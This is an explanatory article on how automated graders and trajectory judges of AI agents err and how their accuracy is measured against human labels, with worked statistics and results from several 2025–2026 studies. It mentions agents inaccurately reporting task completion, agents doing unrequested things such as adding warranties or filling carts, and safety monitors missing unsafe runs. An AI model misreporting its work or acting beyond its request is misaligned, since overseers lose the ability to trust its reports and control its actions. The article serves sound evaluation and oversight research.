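# Testing automated graders of AI agents: how wrong verdicts arise and how to measure them

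## What automated graders do and the two ways they err

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by clicking, typing, running commands or calling other software, and uses each result to choose its next action. Developers run agents on far more tasks than people can check by hand, so they leave much of the checking to software. An automated grader is software that gives a verdict on an agent's attempt, such as "success" or "unsafe". Some graders are short programs that test a file or a database entry, and others are language models that read a record of the attempt. All of them make mistakes, and can either pass an attempt that failed or did harm, or fail an attempt that was fine.

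### A run and its trajectory

An agent might be asked to book a table for two at a named restaurant at seven on Friday evening. It opens a booking site, searches for the restaurant, sets the date, time and party size, picks a slot, enters the customer's details and presses the confirm button. Then it writes a final reply, such as "Your table is booked." *Agent Q* (2024) tested web agents on the live booking site OpenTable, where tasks like this took 13.9 steps on average. Some needed extra steps, for example because the browser started in the wrong city or the requested slot was gone. If the slot was gone, the agent might have to choose the closest one available.

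One attempt at a task is a run, and the record of the run is its trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

Here s_t is the screenshot at step t and a_t is an action, such as a click. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) adds the agent's written reasoning before each action. For agents that call software tools directly, the tools' responses replace the screenshots, and the record ends with the final reply.

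What an agent reports in its trajectory can differ from the outcome, so the report needs checking. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message reports a booked flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock websites that log events such as selected dates, basket changes and payments. They compared the log with the agents' own completion signals on 152 tasks. One agent configuration signalled completion on every task, but the log confirmed completion on 59% of them. Another completed 87 tasks but did not signal completion on 18 of those.

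### Kinds of grader

A scripted checker is a program that tests fixed conditions. For the restaurant task, it might look in the booking database for an entry with the right name, date, time and party size. Checkers differ a good deal in what they inspect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the checkers of several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with their own graders. The checkers of OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, read the final state of a virtual machine. WebArena, a set of web tasks, has checkers that test the agent's answer, the web address and the page. AssistantBench compares an answer found on the open web with a stored reference.

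Scripts are fast, cheap to run and repeatable, but they test only what their writers thought of. A script written to expect a booking through one site may fail a valid booking through another. A script that reads only the end result also doesn't check how the agent reached it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs from MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in electronic health records, and deleted a required laboratory check from 38 of them while keeping the order that depended on it. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38.

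A trajectory judge is a language model that reads some or all of the trajectory and returns a verdict. The part it reads is called its view. Ghafouri's experiment used four views. The first contained only the task and final answer, the second added the agent's tool calls, the third added the record system's responses, and the fourth was the full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning.

In the restaurant task, a judge with the narrowest view receives only the request and the agent's reply, "Your table is booked." Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that refunds the right amount without first checking eligibility. Its reply is the same as that of an agent that did check, so the judge receives identical input in both cases, and a more capable judge model would do no better.

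A judge that receives every step at least has evidence of the missing check. In practice, judges often receive only a selection, because a long run produces more screenshots than a model handles well. Rosset and colleagues compare two widely used judges for web agents. WebVoyager's judge receives the final answer and, by default, up to the last 30 screenshots, but no action history. WebJudge receives the full action history and the screenshots it rates most relevant, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

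Even a complete recording may not show whether an agent completed its task. For example, edited text can appear on the screen without having been saved (Sun, Yu and colleagues, *VeriCUA*, 2026). An agentic judge deals with this by inspecting the machine itself. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reported that it had switched on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The judge found nothing decisive in the agent's screenshots, so it opened the system menu and then used the command line to check the settings. It correctly concluded that the task had failed.

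Access of this kind helps, but it does not make a judge reliable. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested judges on 516 labelled trajectories and found that tools and access to the environment raised their F1, a combined accuracy score defined below, by an average of 0.13, to 0.72 out of 1. Sun and colleagues compared three graders on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software. A judge that read the trajectory in one pass accepted 24.8% of the failed runs, a checking script written by a model accepted 21.7%, and their agentic judge accepted 5.4%. Part of that gain came with more rejections of successful runs. The agentic judge abstained on 30% of runs, and the comparison counted each of these as a "fail", so it rejected 40% of the successful runs, against the script's 27.5%. The reference verdicts also came from the benchmark's official checker, which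 is itself a grader and can be wrong.

None of these graders observes success directly. Dong and colleagues describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline, affected by the task, the recorded evidence, the grader and the way results are reported. For example, the restaurant may have closed since someone wrote the task, or the recording may stop just before the confirmation page.

### False reassurance and false alarm

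A false reassurance is a verdict of "success" or "safe" on a run that failed or was unsafe. For example, the judge reads "Your table is booked" and passes the run, although no table was booked. A false alarm is a verdict of "failure" or "unsafe" on a run that succeeded or was safe. Counting a fault in the environment, such as a booking site that was down, against the agent is also a false alarm.

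Research papers mostly use the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative", but the same term can name opposite errors in different papers, depending on which verdict counts as positive. For a judge of task completion, the positive verdict is usually success. When Rosset and colleagues or Sun and colleagues report a false positive, they mean that the judge passed a failed run. For a judge that looks for faults or danger, the positive verdict is the flag. Mohammadi's false positive is a flag on a clean run, and *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for agents, defines its false positive rate as the share of safe trajectories in which the filter intervenes.

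| Work | What counts as positive | Term in the paper | What happened | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | success | false positive | a failed run passed | false reassurance |
| Dong and colleagues | success | false negative | a successful run failed | false alarm |
| Mohammadi; *DreamGuard* | fault or danger | false positive | a clean or safe run drew a flag | false alarm |

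*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses both conventions. It first calls a wrongly flagged safe run a false positive. It then trains a model to find such runs, treating "safe" as the positive class, so the false alarms become hidden positives.

### Measuring a grader's accuracy

Suppose a safety judge has graded 1,000 runs, of which 20 were in fact unsafe. The judge flags 70% of the unsafe runs and, wrongly, 5% of the safe ones. A confusion matrix sets its verdicts against the true labels:

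| | Run was unsafe | Run was safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge returned "unsafe" | a = 14 | b = 49 (false alarms) | 63 |
| Judge returned "safe" | c = 6 (false reassurances) | d = 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | n = 1,000 |

With "unsafe" as the positive verdict, the usual measures are:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags: a / (a + c) = 14/20 = 70%.
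- Specificity is the share of safe runs that it leaves alone: d / (b + d) = 931/980 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: a / (a + b) = 14/63, or about 22%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (a + d) / n = 945/1,000 = 94.5%.
- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.34.

The first two have the same definitions in medicine, and *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* uses the same four-cell table to present them for diagnostic tests.

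The judge's accuracy of 94.5% is lower than the 98% a program would score by returning "safe" every time. So few runs in this set are unsafe that accuracy mostly measures how often the judge labels safe runs correctly.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of agreement statistics, gives the formula for a table of this shape:

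κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c), where p_o = (a + d) / n and p_c = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.945, and p_c is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 63 flags at random. The judge would then correctly return "unsafe" in 0.063 × 0.02 of cases and "safe" in 0.937 × 0.98, a total of about 0.920. Kappa is (0.945 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 0.32 with unrounded inputs. The program that always returns "safe" gets a kappa of exactly 0.

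Relying on the judge's verdicts in this example would also lead to an overestimate of how often the agent misbehaves. The judge flags 63 runs, so a report based on its verdicts would put the unsafe rate at 6.3%, more than three times the true 2%, because the 49 false alarms far outnumber the 6 misses. Someone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct this estimate.

Most of these figures also move with the base rate, the share of runs that are unsafe to begin with. Here is the same judge on two sets of 1,000 runs:

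| | 20 unsafe runs | 500 unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Precision | 22% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Unsafe rate the judge reports | 6.3% | 37.5% |

Test sets often contain a much larger share of bad runs than real use does, which makes a judge's precision look higher than it would be in practice. In Mohammadi's test set, three-quarters of the runs were faulty, and about 85% of the flags from a reply-only judge were correct. Mohammadi calculated that if only 5% of runs were faulty, 9% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from one set to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can change with the population tested. That caveat probably matters a lot for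 graders, because a judge may not catch subtle faults at the same rate as crude ones.

Papers differ in which outcome they count as positive, and sensitivity and specificity swap when that choice changes. The share of bad runs that a judge misses is one minus the sensitivity for a safety judge, which counts unsafe runs as positive, but one minus the specificity for a completion judge, which counts successful runs as positive. Precision and F1 also change, while accuracy and kappa stay the same. Papers also use two different denominators for the "false positive rate". *DreamGuard* divides false alarms by all safe runs, which gives 5% in the example above. The paper on false alarm auditing divides them by all alarms. It reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were on safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate. Calculated this way, the rate in the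 example is 78%.

### What depends on the verdicts

The most visible use of automated graders is to produce benchmark scores. Rosset and colleagues used two judges to grade the same 594 runs of Fara-7B, a small web agent, on the WebVoyager tasks. The success rate was 74.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% with their stricter one.

Developers also use verdicts in training, either to pick runs for an agent to imitate or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. Ghafouri cites Doctor-R1, a clinical agent whose training reward comes from a judge that scores each turn, partly for safety. A false reassurance is especially harmful in training because the agent learns to repeat a failure. For this reason, Lù and colleagues chose precision, the share of runs judged successful that did succeed, as their main measure.

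Companies rely on graders when they decide what to release. Anthropic's guide recommends regression suites, which are sets of tasks that an agent should pass almost every time. It treats a falling score as a sign that something has broken. False alarms in such a suite make engineers look for faults that do not exist, and a false reassurance can lead a company to release a broken version.

Published claims about safety also depend on graders. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) used both a small trajectory judge and human review to label a tool-using agent's runs, and the two sets of labels agreed on all 34 cases. This is reassuring, but a judge that disagrees with its human reviewers about 8% of the time could still match them on 34 cases in a row.

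## Defining the verdict and labelling a reference set

To measure a grader, its developers need a reference set, a collection of runs with trusted labels. Someone has to write down what the verdict means before labelling starts. Annotators then have to apply that definition consistently to a sample that includes runs on which the grader could make each kind of error.

### Process and outcome

Suppose the agent booking a restaurant table reaches a page that requires a login it does not have, so it tells the user and stops. Rosset and colleagues would give this run two verdicts. The process verdict covers how well the agent acted, given what it could see and control. The outcome verdict covers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This run passes on process but fails on outcome because the table was not booked.

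| | Outcome: success | Outcome: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Process: good | The agent books the right table. | The site demands a login. The agent reports this and stops. |
| Process: poor | The agent picks a slot without checking the date, which happens to be right. | The agent books Saturday instead of Friday. |

A definition can easily leave out cases like the lucky booking, where a poor process leads to an acceptable result. In the scenarios Rosset and colleagues list for their grader, process and outcome differ only when the environment blocks the agent. But Mohammadi's refund without an eligibility check also combines a poor process with an acceptable result, and an outcome verdict alone would pass it. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of labelled runs for testing judges of desktop agents, covers such cases by marking bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones.

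Grading an agent on process instead of outcome can change its score a lot. Rosset and colleagues used their trajectory judge, the Universal Verifier, to grade 597 runs of a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. The judge passed 63.5% of the runs on process and 39.9% on outcome.

A definition also needs rules for awkward cases, and published reference sets differ on these. Suppose an agent buys the requested product and adds a warranty nobody asked for. Rosset and colleagues count this as an outcome failure, and *CUARewardBench* also counts harmful side effects against success. Lù and colleagues ask their annotators about side effects in a separate question, so the same run could be a success with a side-effect label. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also grade side effects separately in *OSReward*, a reference set of computer-use runs, but only for successful runs. The lowest grade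 is for lasting harm, such as deleting mail that the agent only had to read. They gave one run this grade and removed it from the set.

Other rules are just as debatable. *OSReward* fails a correct answer if the agent neither obtained nor checked it in the environment. Rosset and colleagues pass an agent that stops before a payment it had no permission to make, even though the user does not yet have the product. They also pass an agent that asks for missing information instead of guessing, and they ignore small inaccuracies such as rounding $5.95 to $6.

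These differences matter when one team uses another's labels. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-read 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and rejected 8 under the new outcome guidelines. With so few runs, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 46%. Some of the 8 may reflect mistakes by the original annotators rather than a difference in definitions. In the one example Rosset and colleagues publish, the task was to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. A second annotator might have caught this error under either definition.

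### Faults in rubrics

Many graders, and many human annotators, work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each. Rosset and colleagues calculate the process score as

process score = points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply to the run. When they need a yes-or-no verdict, they pass runs that score at least 0.8. By their rough estimate, better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in their judge's agreement with people. They describe several faults to look for.

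A rubric can include invented criteria, which are requirements the user never set. For example, one task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. A language model wrote the rubric and included points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 (56%) and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 (83%) and passed.

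A rubric can also penalize the same mistake twice. One task was to find the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. A poorly written rubric would deduct points for both steps. Rosset and colleagues grade each step on the information the agent had at the time, so the agent loses points only for choosing the wrong name. The outcome is still a failure, because the user gets the wrong person's net worth.

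Rubrics also go wrong when their writer has already seen the run. An early version of the Universal Verifier wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call, so its criteria tended to fit what the agent had done. The current version writes the rubric from the task alone. The same precaution makes sense for people, who may also adjust a vague standard to fit the run they are judging.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. One user wanted the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or a report that no such flights were available. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and 4 for the seat price. If there were no direct flights, a perfect run could earn only 9 of the 13 points, or 69%, and would fail. In that case, the score has to exclude the seat-price criterion from both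 the points earned and the points available.

No rubric can list everything an agent might do unasked. In one run, the user wanted to compare delivery options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in a shopping cart. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass over each run to look for such side effects.

Trying out the tasks by hand exposes other faults. For *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of iPhone tasks, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had people carry out all 175 candidate tasks on a simulator. Of these, 44 needed correction, some because a rubric mentioned app states that no agent could reach. The researchers later compared a judge's verdicts on individual criteria with human verdicts. The judge agreed with people on all 27 criteria about taps and selections, but disagreed on about 15% of those about what the agent reported. Where a task allows criteria about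 visible events, they are probably easier to label consistently.

### Who labels, and how many times

*OSReward* used six annotators, all graduate students in computer science, who first tried out the applications themselves. For each run they read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, then gave a verdict and wrote down why. Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 runs and agreed on a label, which did not have to match the majority's.

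The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems rather than force a label on them. This makes the labels cleaner, but a grader in daily use may have to judge such runs too, so the number discarded is worth reporting. The finished set has 1,019 runs and took about 800 hours, or some 47 minutes per run. When reviewers re-examined 373 runs as candidates for a harder subset, they still found 18 with wrong labels.

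Labels made on smaller budgets are less certain. Lù and colleagues used six experts, who discussed ambiguous runs and could inspect the environment when screenshots were not enough. They measured agreement only on one agent's runs on one benchmark, where two annotators agreed on 89.3% of runs. If every run has one right verdict, one annotator is wrong whenever the two disagree, so at least 5% of the individual labels in that sample were wrong, averaged across the two annotators. A judge that was always right would have appeared to make mistakes when scored against those labels.

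In *iOSWorld*, four annotators each labelled different runs, and the judge's agreement with each annotator, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Because no two annotators labelled the same run, we can't tell whether they labelled differently or some runs were harder. Having two people label even a random fifth of the runs would help distinguish these explanations.

Rosset and colleagues' reference set, CUAVerifierBench, has two parts. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, labelled another 106. The outside annotators first practised on 10 runs with known labels. At least two people then labelled each run for both process and outcome, and a third broke ties. The final outcome label was the majority verdict, and the final process label was based on the median rubric score, with 0.8 as the pass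 mark.

On the 103 runs with two annotators, the annotators agreed on 79.6% of outcome verdicts (kappa 0.57) and 72.8% of process verdicts (kappa 0.45). People evidently find it harder to agree on whether an agent acted well than on whether it finished the task. A process judge is therefore likely to look worse than an outcome judge, even if it is just as good.

### Blind and informed labels

The Browserbase annotators labelled each run twice. The first time, they saw the Universal Verifier's rubric but not its scores or verdict. The second time, they saw the scores and verdict and were asked whether they agreed.

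| | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between verifier and people, outcome | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa between verifier and people, process | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Human-labelled successes that the verifier failed, outcome | 62% | 35% |
| Agreement between two annotators, outcome | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators, outcome | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome judgements. Of these changes, 33 agreed with the verifier's verdict, 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success. The remaining change went against the verifier's verdict.

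Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the verifier notices things people miss, and some of the annotators' feedback supports this interpretation. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent found a list of Brooklyn maps but never gave it to the user. In another run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, but the search results showed a cheaper one than it chose. The annotator could check both points in the record. People did not always accept the verifier's verdict, which differed from the human label on about 22 of the 106 runs before they saw it and on about 10 afterwards.

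The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed it in crowdworkers who labelled subjective material with suggestions from a language model, but left open whether specialists would resist it better. The Browserbase annotators saw arguments for only one side, and none were deliberately shown a wrong verdict.

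Both effects probably contributed, but we can't tell from the published numbers how much each did. A follow-up experiment could show annotators some false verdicts with plausible reasons and count how often they accepted them. It could also give the 34 changed cases to new annotators, with the cited evidence but without the verdict.

The distinction affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For the Browserbase runs, that conclusion depends on the informed labels. On the blind labels, the verifier's outcome kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people. The informed labels also put rival judges at a disadvantage, because annotators never saw those judges' reasons. The in-house labels, which give a kappa of 0.64, are separate evidence for the verifier.

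The kappa between annotators fell slightly even though their raw agreement rose. Most changes were from success to failure, so successes became rarer and agreement by chance more likely. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 53% to 63%.

A sensible procedure is to collect blind labels first and keep an unchanged copy. The grader's reasons can then help annotators find mistakes, as long as anyone who changes a label cites the step or screenshot that justifies it. Some runs on which the grader and the annotators agree also need review. If people review only the disagreements, corrections can only raise the grader's measured accuracy, because mistakes that it shares with the annotators stay in the labels.

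### When experts disagree for good reasons

Labellers can sometimes disagree about a verdict without either being mistaken. If a user asks for a table through resy.com and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, some users would be satisfied and others would not. Rosset and colleagues also give the example of a question about where the 2025 NeurIPS conference took place. The conference had a secondary venue in Mexico City, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer may omit it.

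*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items with more than one correct rating and finds that how researchers collect ratings, combine them and measure agreement can change which judge ranks highest. A majority vote hides the problem, because a label that won three votes to two looks the same as a unanimous one.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether security agents stay within the limits a client has set, kept the individual votes. Five annotators labelled 100 runs and were unanimous on 68. The judge disagreed with the majority on 1 of those 68 runs and on 8 of the 32 contested ones, so its overall accuracy of 91% combines 99% on unanimous runs with 75% on contested ones. The lower accuracy on contested runs may reflect unclear limits as much as errors by the judge.

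Reporting the two figures separately is more informative than averaging them. If many runs are contested, the definition probably needs another rule, such as one stating whether a named website is a requirement or a preference. For cases that no rule settles, annotators could have a third option, "either verdict is defensible", and the grader would not be marked wrong on those runs.

### Tests for replacing annotators with a model

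Labelling takes a person 47 minutes a run, so using a model for some of it could save time. Two related statistical tests check whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with at least three annotators on 50 to 100 items. For each annotator in turn, it checks on every item whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. The model beats the annotator if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the annotator's, after a deduction from the annotator's share because human labels cost more. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

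That test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical for long runs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove the requirement. Their test draws a random sample of the items and takes, for example, three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much the agreement within the panel changes. It repeats this many times with new random samples. With R_h for the agreement among people and R_m for the agreement of the mixed panel, the model passes if

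R_m − R_h + ε > 0

in at least about 95% of the samples. By default, the allowance ε is a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − R_h, with an adjustment for the size of the panel. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, ε is 0.04 before that adjustment, and the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested, and in 47% when each model used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level people share little judgement for a model to match.

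Passing this test would not be enough to justify using a model to produce reference labels for agent runs. The test compares the model with a typical annotator, but the labels in *OSReward* come from three annotators, with a senior review where they disagreed. A model can also pass while making the same mistakes as the annotators. If both tend to believe an agent's confident final reply, agreement stays high when the model replaces a person, even when the reply is wrong. Finally, the test gives a single pass or fail, which does not distinguish between accepting failed runs and rejecting successful ones.

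### Choosing which runs to label

Annotators don't have time to read every run, but giving them only the runs a grader flagged can introduce what medicine calls verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so biopsies reveal little about how many cancers the test misses. Counting only the people with a confirmed diagnosis makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

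The same thing happens with graders. A team that checks only the runs a safety judge flagged will find the judge's false alarms but none of the unsafe runs it missed. A team that checks only the runs a completion judge failed will find some successes and raise the agent's score, but the score will still count the failures the judge passed as successes.

The remedy is to label both flagged and cleared runs, then re-weight them to match their shares of all runs. Suppose a safety judge has graded 1,000 runs and flagged 100. Annotators label 50 flagged runs, of which 40 are unsafe, and 50 cleared runs, of which 1 is unsafe. The judge flagged 40 of the 41 unsafe runs in this sample, which suggests a sensitivity of 98%. That figure is too high because the sample contains half of the flagged runs but only one in 18 of the cleared ones.

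| | All runs | Labelled | Found unsafe | Each labelled run stands for | Estimated unsafe | Estimated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 40 | 2 runs | 80 | 20 |
| Cleared | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 runs | 18 | 882 |

Re-weighting lowers sensitivity to 80 / (80 + 18), or 82%, and raises specificity from 49/59 (83%) in the raw sample to 882/902 (98%). *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the medical version of this calculation, the Begg and Greenes method, which applies the proportions found among verified patients to the unverified ones. The calculation works only if the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs with each verdict. If annotators pick cleared runs that look suspicious, each one can no longer be counted as 18 cleared runs.

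The runs should also come from the agents that the grader will judge. All 106 Browserbase runs came from Fara-7B. In *iOSWorld*, the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.77 on 128 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.49 on 32 runs of Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini sample is small and its annotators had less calibration, so the difference may be partly noise. Even so, the kappa on the Claude runs would have been a poor predictor of the kappa on the Gemini runs.

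### How many labels are enough

The estimate of 82% in the example is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on a single unsafe run among the cleared ones. An exact 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, shows how much:

| Labelled runs | Unsafe | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged | 40 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 50 cleared | 1 | 2% | 0.05% to 10.6% |

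The second interval puts the number of missed unsafe runs among the 900 cleared runs anywhere from zero or one to about 96. Even if the estimate of 80 unsafe flagged runs were exactly right, sensitivity could be anywhere from 45% to 99%. Labelling more flagged runs would hardly narrow that range. If annotators instead labelled 300 cleared runs and found 6 unsafe, the same 2%, the range would narrow to about 67% to 92%. Re-weighting removes the bias, but the estimate remains imprecise when few misses are observed. The simulation study on verification bias similarly concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

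Even if annotators check n runs and find no errors, the grader's true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A grader with error rate p makes no errors in n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 60 runs without an error are enough to rule out an error rate above 5%, and 300 are needed to rule out one above 1%. When Caldwell and colleagues audited their judge with a sample of flagged and cleared runs, an expert found no violations among the 50 cleared ones, so up to 6% of cleared runs could still contain violations.

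Here n counts only the runs in which the error was possible. If a judge makes no mistakes on 300 runs, but only 10 of them were unsafe, then n is 10 for missed unsafe runs. The judge could still miss about a quarter of unsafe runs in general.

These formulas also assume that the runs are independent. Ten attempts at the same task often go wrong in the same way, so they contain less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. Caldwell and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when calculating intervals for their results.

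Some of the labelled runs should stay out of the grader's development. Rosset and colleagues improved their verifier over 32 experiments, measuring each version against the 140 in-house runs, so it agrees with those labels partly because they tuned it on them. Caldwell and colleagues labelled a second sample because their first 100 labelled runs had been available while they built the judge. Lù and colleagues set aside 196 of their 1,302 runs for development and kept the other 1,106 for testing.

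## Measuring trajectory judges against human labels

Researchers who compare trajectory judges with human labels get very different results. One web judge passed 60% of the failed runs in its test, while a newer judge passed about 1% in a different test. But the newer judge also rejected about a third of the successful runs, so a judge that rarely makes one kind of error can still often make the other.

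### Judges and scripts on web tasks

In 2025, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on AgentRewardBench, their set of 1,302 expert-labelled runs. The runs came from agents built on four language models and covered five sets of web tasks. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs (its recall).

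The benchmarks' own scripted checkers mostly made the opposite mistake, failing runs that had succeeded. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the script failed the run because it accepted only the park's name.

The two kinds of grader gave very different success rates on the WebArena tasks:

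| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripted checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high, while the scripts scored them all too low. The size of the error also differed between agents. Both graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

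Like any precision figure, the 70% depends on the share of runs that succeed. On the three largest sets of tasks, experts passed only about 27% of runs. At that rate, a judge with the GPT-4o judge's precision and recall would pass about 13% of the failed runs. If half of the runs had succeeded, the same judge's precision would be about 86%.

### Stricter models and false alarms

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on their two labelled sets. They first ran the older judges with the models their developers had chosen, then with GPT-5.2, the model inside the Universal Verifier. These are the results for outcome verdicts:

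| Judge and model | False reassurance, in-house (140 runs) | False alarms, in-house | Kappa, in-house | False reassurance, Browserbase (106 runs) | False alarms, Browserbase | Kappa, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
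| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, which makes it useful for choosing runs to train on. It is less suitable for reporting a success rate because it would report about 39% for the in-house runs, while the accuracy figures imply that about 57% succeeded.

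Some of these percentages rest on very few runs. The in-house set contains about 60 failed runs, so a false reassurance rate of 1% means the verifier passed one of them or none. The true rate could easily be 5%, and the developers had tuned the verifier on this set. The Browserbase set contains about 18 successful runs, so a false alarm rate of 31% means the verifier rejected five or six of them. On the annotators' blind labels, the false alarm rate was twice as high. The verifier's kappa on the in-house runs also varied from 0.64 to 0.71 across repetitions with identical prompts.

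Switching to GPT-5.2 made both older judges much stricter. In-house, WebVoyager's false reassurance fell from 45% to 10%, but its false alarms rose from 24% to 44%. The new model received the same evidence as the old one, with no action history for WebVoyager and only a selection of screenshots for WebJudge. When that evidence does not settle whether a task succeeded, a strict model probably fails runs that a lenient one would pass, which reduces false reassurance but adds false alarms.

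Adding the two error rates gives a rough measure of how much of a change was real improvement and how much only traded one kind of error for the other. A grader that guesses has a total of 100%, however strict it is. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's total fell from 69% to 54% on the in-house runs and from 72% to 46% on the Browserbase runs, so it improved. WebJudge's total rose from 55% to 64% in-house and from 52% to 55% on Browserbase. The Universal Verifier's totals were 33% in-house and 39% on Browserbase.

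Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not just from a stronger model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, give a reason to doubt that elaborate designs help in general. They tested six judging methods with five models on 931 labelled phone-agent runs, 53% of which had succeeded. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

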